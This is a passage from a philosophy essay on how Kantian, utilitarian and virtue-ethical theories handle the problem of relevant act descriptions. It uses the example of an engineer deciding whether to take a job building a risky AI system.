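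These replies give good reasons for continuing to judge maxims, but Hoesch and Sticker think they don't answer the most serious version of the objection. If one policy can lead to both right and wrong acts, learning that the policy fails doesn't show whether a particular act is wrong, which people also want to know. Someone who is drowning cares more about whether anybody pulls him out than about his rescuer's principles. Kantians can say that Kant was mainly interested in maxims, as O'Neill sometimes suggests, but Kant often makes claims about acts as well.

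Kahn (2020), in *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, also argues that recent replies to Parfit fail. His solution draws on the *Metaphysics of Morals* and uses the universal law formula to determine the moral status of particular actions, types of action, and maxims. In the engineer's case, her maxim of always taking the highest offer may be bad, while testing brakes is a good type of work, and starting at the brake company on Monday may be wrong because she has promised to start somewhere else. Separating these verdicts removes the absurdity about the coat. But someone must still say which type her action belongs to before a verdict on that type can apply to it.

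### Borrowing a better maxim

Pogge and Nyholm also suggested that an act is permissible if and only if someone could do it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist may pay his debts because an honest person could pay them on a good principle.

Parfit objected that this would permit everything. The thief who robs a woman in a white dress could always find a maxim that applies so rarely that he could will it as a law, and the engineer would only need Wording 4 (narrowed). Hoesch and Sticker therefore add that a permissible maxim may mention only morally relevant features, though it need not mention all of them. This requirement excludes the dress, the name and the month.

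Letting people omit relevant features from their maxims looks risky, because Wording 1 (any job) omits the danger. Hoesch and Sticker address this with an argument about general maxims. Suppose a man's maxim is to keep his promises to friends. He has promised to lend a friend money for luxuries, but he owes the same money to someone who needs it. If the maxim means keeping such promises no matter what, nobody could rationally will it as a law, because they might be among its victims. If it includes the unstated condition "as long as nothing else important is at stake", people could will it as a law, but it doesn't apply to his situation.

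The same choice arises for Wording 1. If it means that the engineer will take any job whatever the work does to other people, it fails. If it means that she will take any job as long as nothing else important is at stake, it passes but doesn't cover the AI job. The graduate's innocent maxim has the same limit, so it can't make building the system permissible, even though he may not be to blame for relying on it. This seems the best answer so far to maxims that leave something out, because it doesn't require accusing the graduate of hiding anything.

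To show that she may sign, the engineer must therefore find a maxim that covers dangerous work and that she could will as a law. Wording 3 (safer hands) may be one. If the next candidate would be less careful, someone could sign the contract on Wording 3, so signing would be permissible even for an engineer who did it for the money. Hoesch and Sticker would still criticise her policy.

But she might not be doing the same thing. An engineer who wants to lower the risk will spend her evenings on failed safety tests and argue with her manager about them, while one who wants the money may do neither. They sign identical contracts, but if the act is the three years of work rather than the signature, the second engineer can't rely on the first one's maxim. Applying the rule about permissible maxims therefore requires deciding how much of what she does counts as one act.

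### "Such acts"

Under Parfit's revision of Kant's formula, an act is wrong unless such acts are permitted by some principle that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. The engineer no longer has to identify her maxim, so self-deception about her motives can't affect the verdict.

She also has to consider what everybody could will. This matters most when a system carries a serious risk but might bring large benefits. If the engineer is likely to die of a disease that the system might cure, she may be able to will that people take the risk. A healthy child stands to gain much less from it, and Parfit's formula requires a principle that the child could rationally will too. People who would bear the risk without the pay seem to have good reason to reject a principle that permits taking such jobs merely for pay and interesting work.

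But "such acts" could refer to many kinds of act. If the engineer's act is helping to endanger people for money, few people could rationally will a principle that permits it. If her act is doing work that someone else would do anyway, a principle that permits it also permits what most postal workers do, and it is hard to see who would object.

Parfit's answer is to describe acts by their morally relevant facts, as in the case of the thief. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* objects that this takes relevance for granted. It also points out that Parfit himself warns Kantians against similar circular reasoning. They can't say that lying is wrong because nobody could rationally will it, and then explain that nobody could will it because it is wrong.

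To solve this problem, Hoesch and Sticker propose that a fact is morally relevant when it affects how much reason we have to want something to happen, and that people can have such reasons before anyone has established a duty. For example, whether a person needs a benefit more than others do is relevant, but her sex and skin colour are not. They also include whether she deserves the benefit, which already looks like a moral judgement, though the proposal could probably work without it. The danger of the system is clearly relevant by this standard, since people have reason to want to stay alive whatever their duties are.

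Replaceability is harder. If the engineer's refusal would change nothing, a person at risk has little reason to want her in particular to refuse. But he has strong reason to want everyone who thinks as she does to refuse, because then there might be nobody to build the system. Whether replaceability counts in her favour therefore depends on whether we consider her act alone or every act of the same kind, and if we consider every act of the same kind, we need to know what that kind is. So the problem of relevant descriptions returns, though in a smaller form, because the description can no longer include her name, the month or the colour of the office.

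### Mill and the utilitarians

If other moral theories avoided the problem, that would be a reason to abandon Kant's test for one of them. Anscombe thought Mill's theory had the same problem. On her reading, Mill holds that when an act falls under a single principle established on grounds of utility, people should follow it. When the act falls under none, or under several that conflict, they should calculate the consequences. She objected that people can describe almost any act so that it falls under several such principles, if it falls under any.

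A utilitarian might defend the principles "don't endanger the public", "support yourself" and "use your talents where they are needed", and the engineer's act falls under all three if she describes it suitably. Mill would then tell her to calculate. If the same is true of nearly every act, his principles hardly ever decide anything, and the distinction between following them and calculating disappears.

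A utilitarian who judges each act directly by its consequences can accept that, since an act's utility doesn't depend on its description. Timmons distinguishes the special problem of relevance, which arises for theories that judge acts under descriptions, from the general problem of saying which features make acts right or wrong. Direct utilitarianism avoids the special problem and answers the general one with a single feature, utility.

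This helps the engineer, who no longer has to decide whether replaceability belongs in her maxim. She compares what will happen if she signs with what will happen if she doesn't, and that comparison already includes the other candidate's work. The drawback is that only the outcome can make her act wrong, not the kind of act it is. If neither outcome is better, a utilitarian of this sort has no objection to her signing, though many people would still think it matters that she helped.

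Most utilitarians don't expect people to calculate before every decision, either. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that if people produce more happiness by acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives. A utilitarian might therefore teach engineers the rule "Don't help build systems that may kill everyone". But an engineer who tried to follow it would face the special problem again, because she would have to decide whether her work counted as helping.

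### Two engineers who see the job differently

Followers of Anscombe often prefer virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do and gives rules little or no role. But if O'Neill is right that the problem affects every theory that judges acts under descriptions, it affects most kinds of virtue ethics too, because "brave" and "reckless" are also descriptions. Taking the job may be brave if the engineer intends to stand up to careless managers, and reckless if she is helping them.

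Anscombe suggested giving up the special moral sense of "ought" and using more specific terms such as "unjust". Some of these work well. People can identify a bilker, someone who gets goods and avoids paying for them, without much philosophy because they share an institution of buying and selling. But they have no equally settled practice for exposing strangers to a small chance of extinction, so they can agree on all the facts of the engineer's job and still disagree about whether to call it "reckless".

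The most radical way to avoid the problem is to stop looking for a principle. According to O'Neill, the philosopher John McDowell holds that moral judgement is a capacity to "read the details of situations". On views like his, a well brought-up person sees what a situation requires without needing a principle to pick out its relevant features. Similarly, an experienced nurse may see that a patient is in trouble before she can say which sign she noticed.

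Suppose two engineers, Dana and Miriam, get the same job offer. Both are conscientious, and they are equally skilled, so neither can say the job suits her abilities better. They have read the same safety reports, give the same odds of a catastrophe and expect the same person to take the job if they refuse. Dana sees the job as a chance to be the careful person her colleagues would need, while Miriam sees it as an invitation to help endanger everyone she knows. Kahn argues in *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types* that the moral status of adopting a maxim can differ from one agent to another. But someone who thinks Dana is permitted to take the job and Miriam is not would still have to say what the difference between them is.

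McDowell writes of a capacity to read predicaments "correctly", so he can say that at least one of Miriam and Dana has misread the offer. They could try to find out which by pointing out details to each other. Miriam might ask Dana to look again at how often the company has overruled its own evaluators. Dana might then see the offer differently, without learning a new principle or even a new fact. Much moral persuasion works like this, and a Kantian has no reason to deny it.

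But they may go through every detail and still disagree. A second nurse can check the patient's blood pressure, but Dana and Miriam have only their own trained perception, and each trusts hers. O'Neill's question about Herman's rules applies to this capacity too. What shows that the capacity picks out the right descriptions? Agreement among well-trained people can't show it here, because Dana and Miriam disagree. Someone could answer that Dana's training was better, but they would have to say what made it better, and the explanation would probably involve a principle.

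A principle gives Miriam and Dana more to discuss. Miriam can ask whether Dana could will that everyone who sees herself as the careful one should join, given that engineers at rival companies see themselves the same way. Dana can ask whether Miriam could will that every careful person refuse and leave such work to the careless. They can discuss both questions without first agreeing on what the job is, though the answers may not settle their disagreement.

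Kantians need trained perception as well. Dunn argues in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (2026) that in Kant, practical reason determines the moral status of types of act, while practical judgement picks out a particular act that belongs to the type. Pure reason therefore can't guide action without judgement. Even if Dana and Miriam agreed on a principle that forbade reckless work and permitted protective work, each would still have to judge which kind she would be doing.
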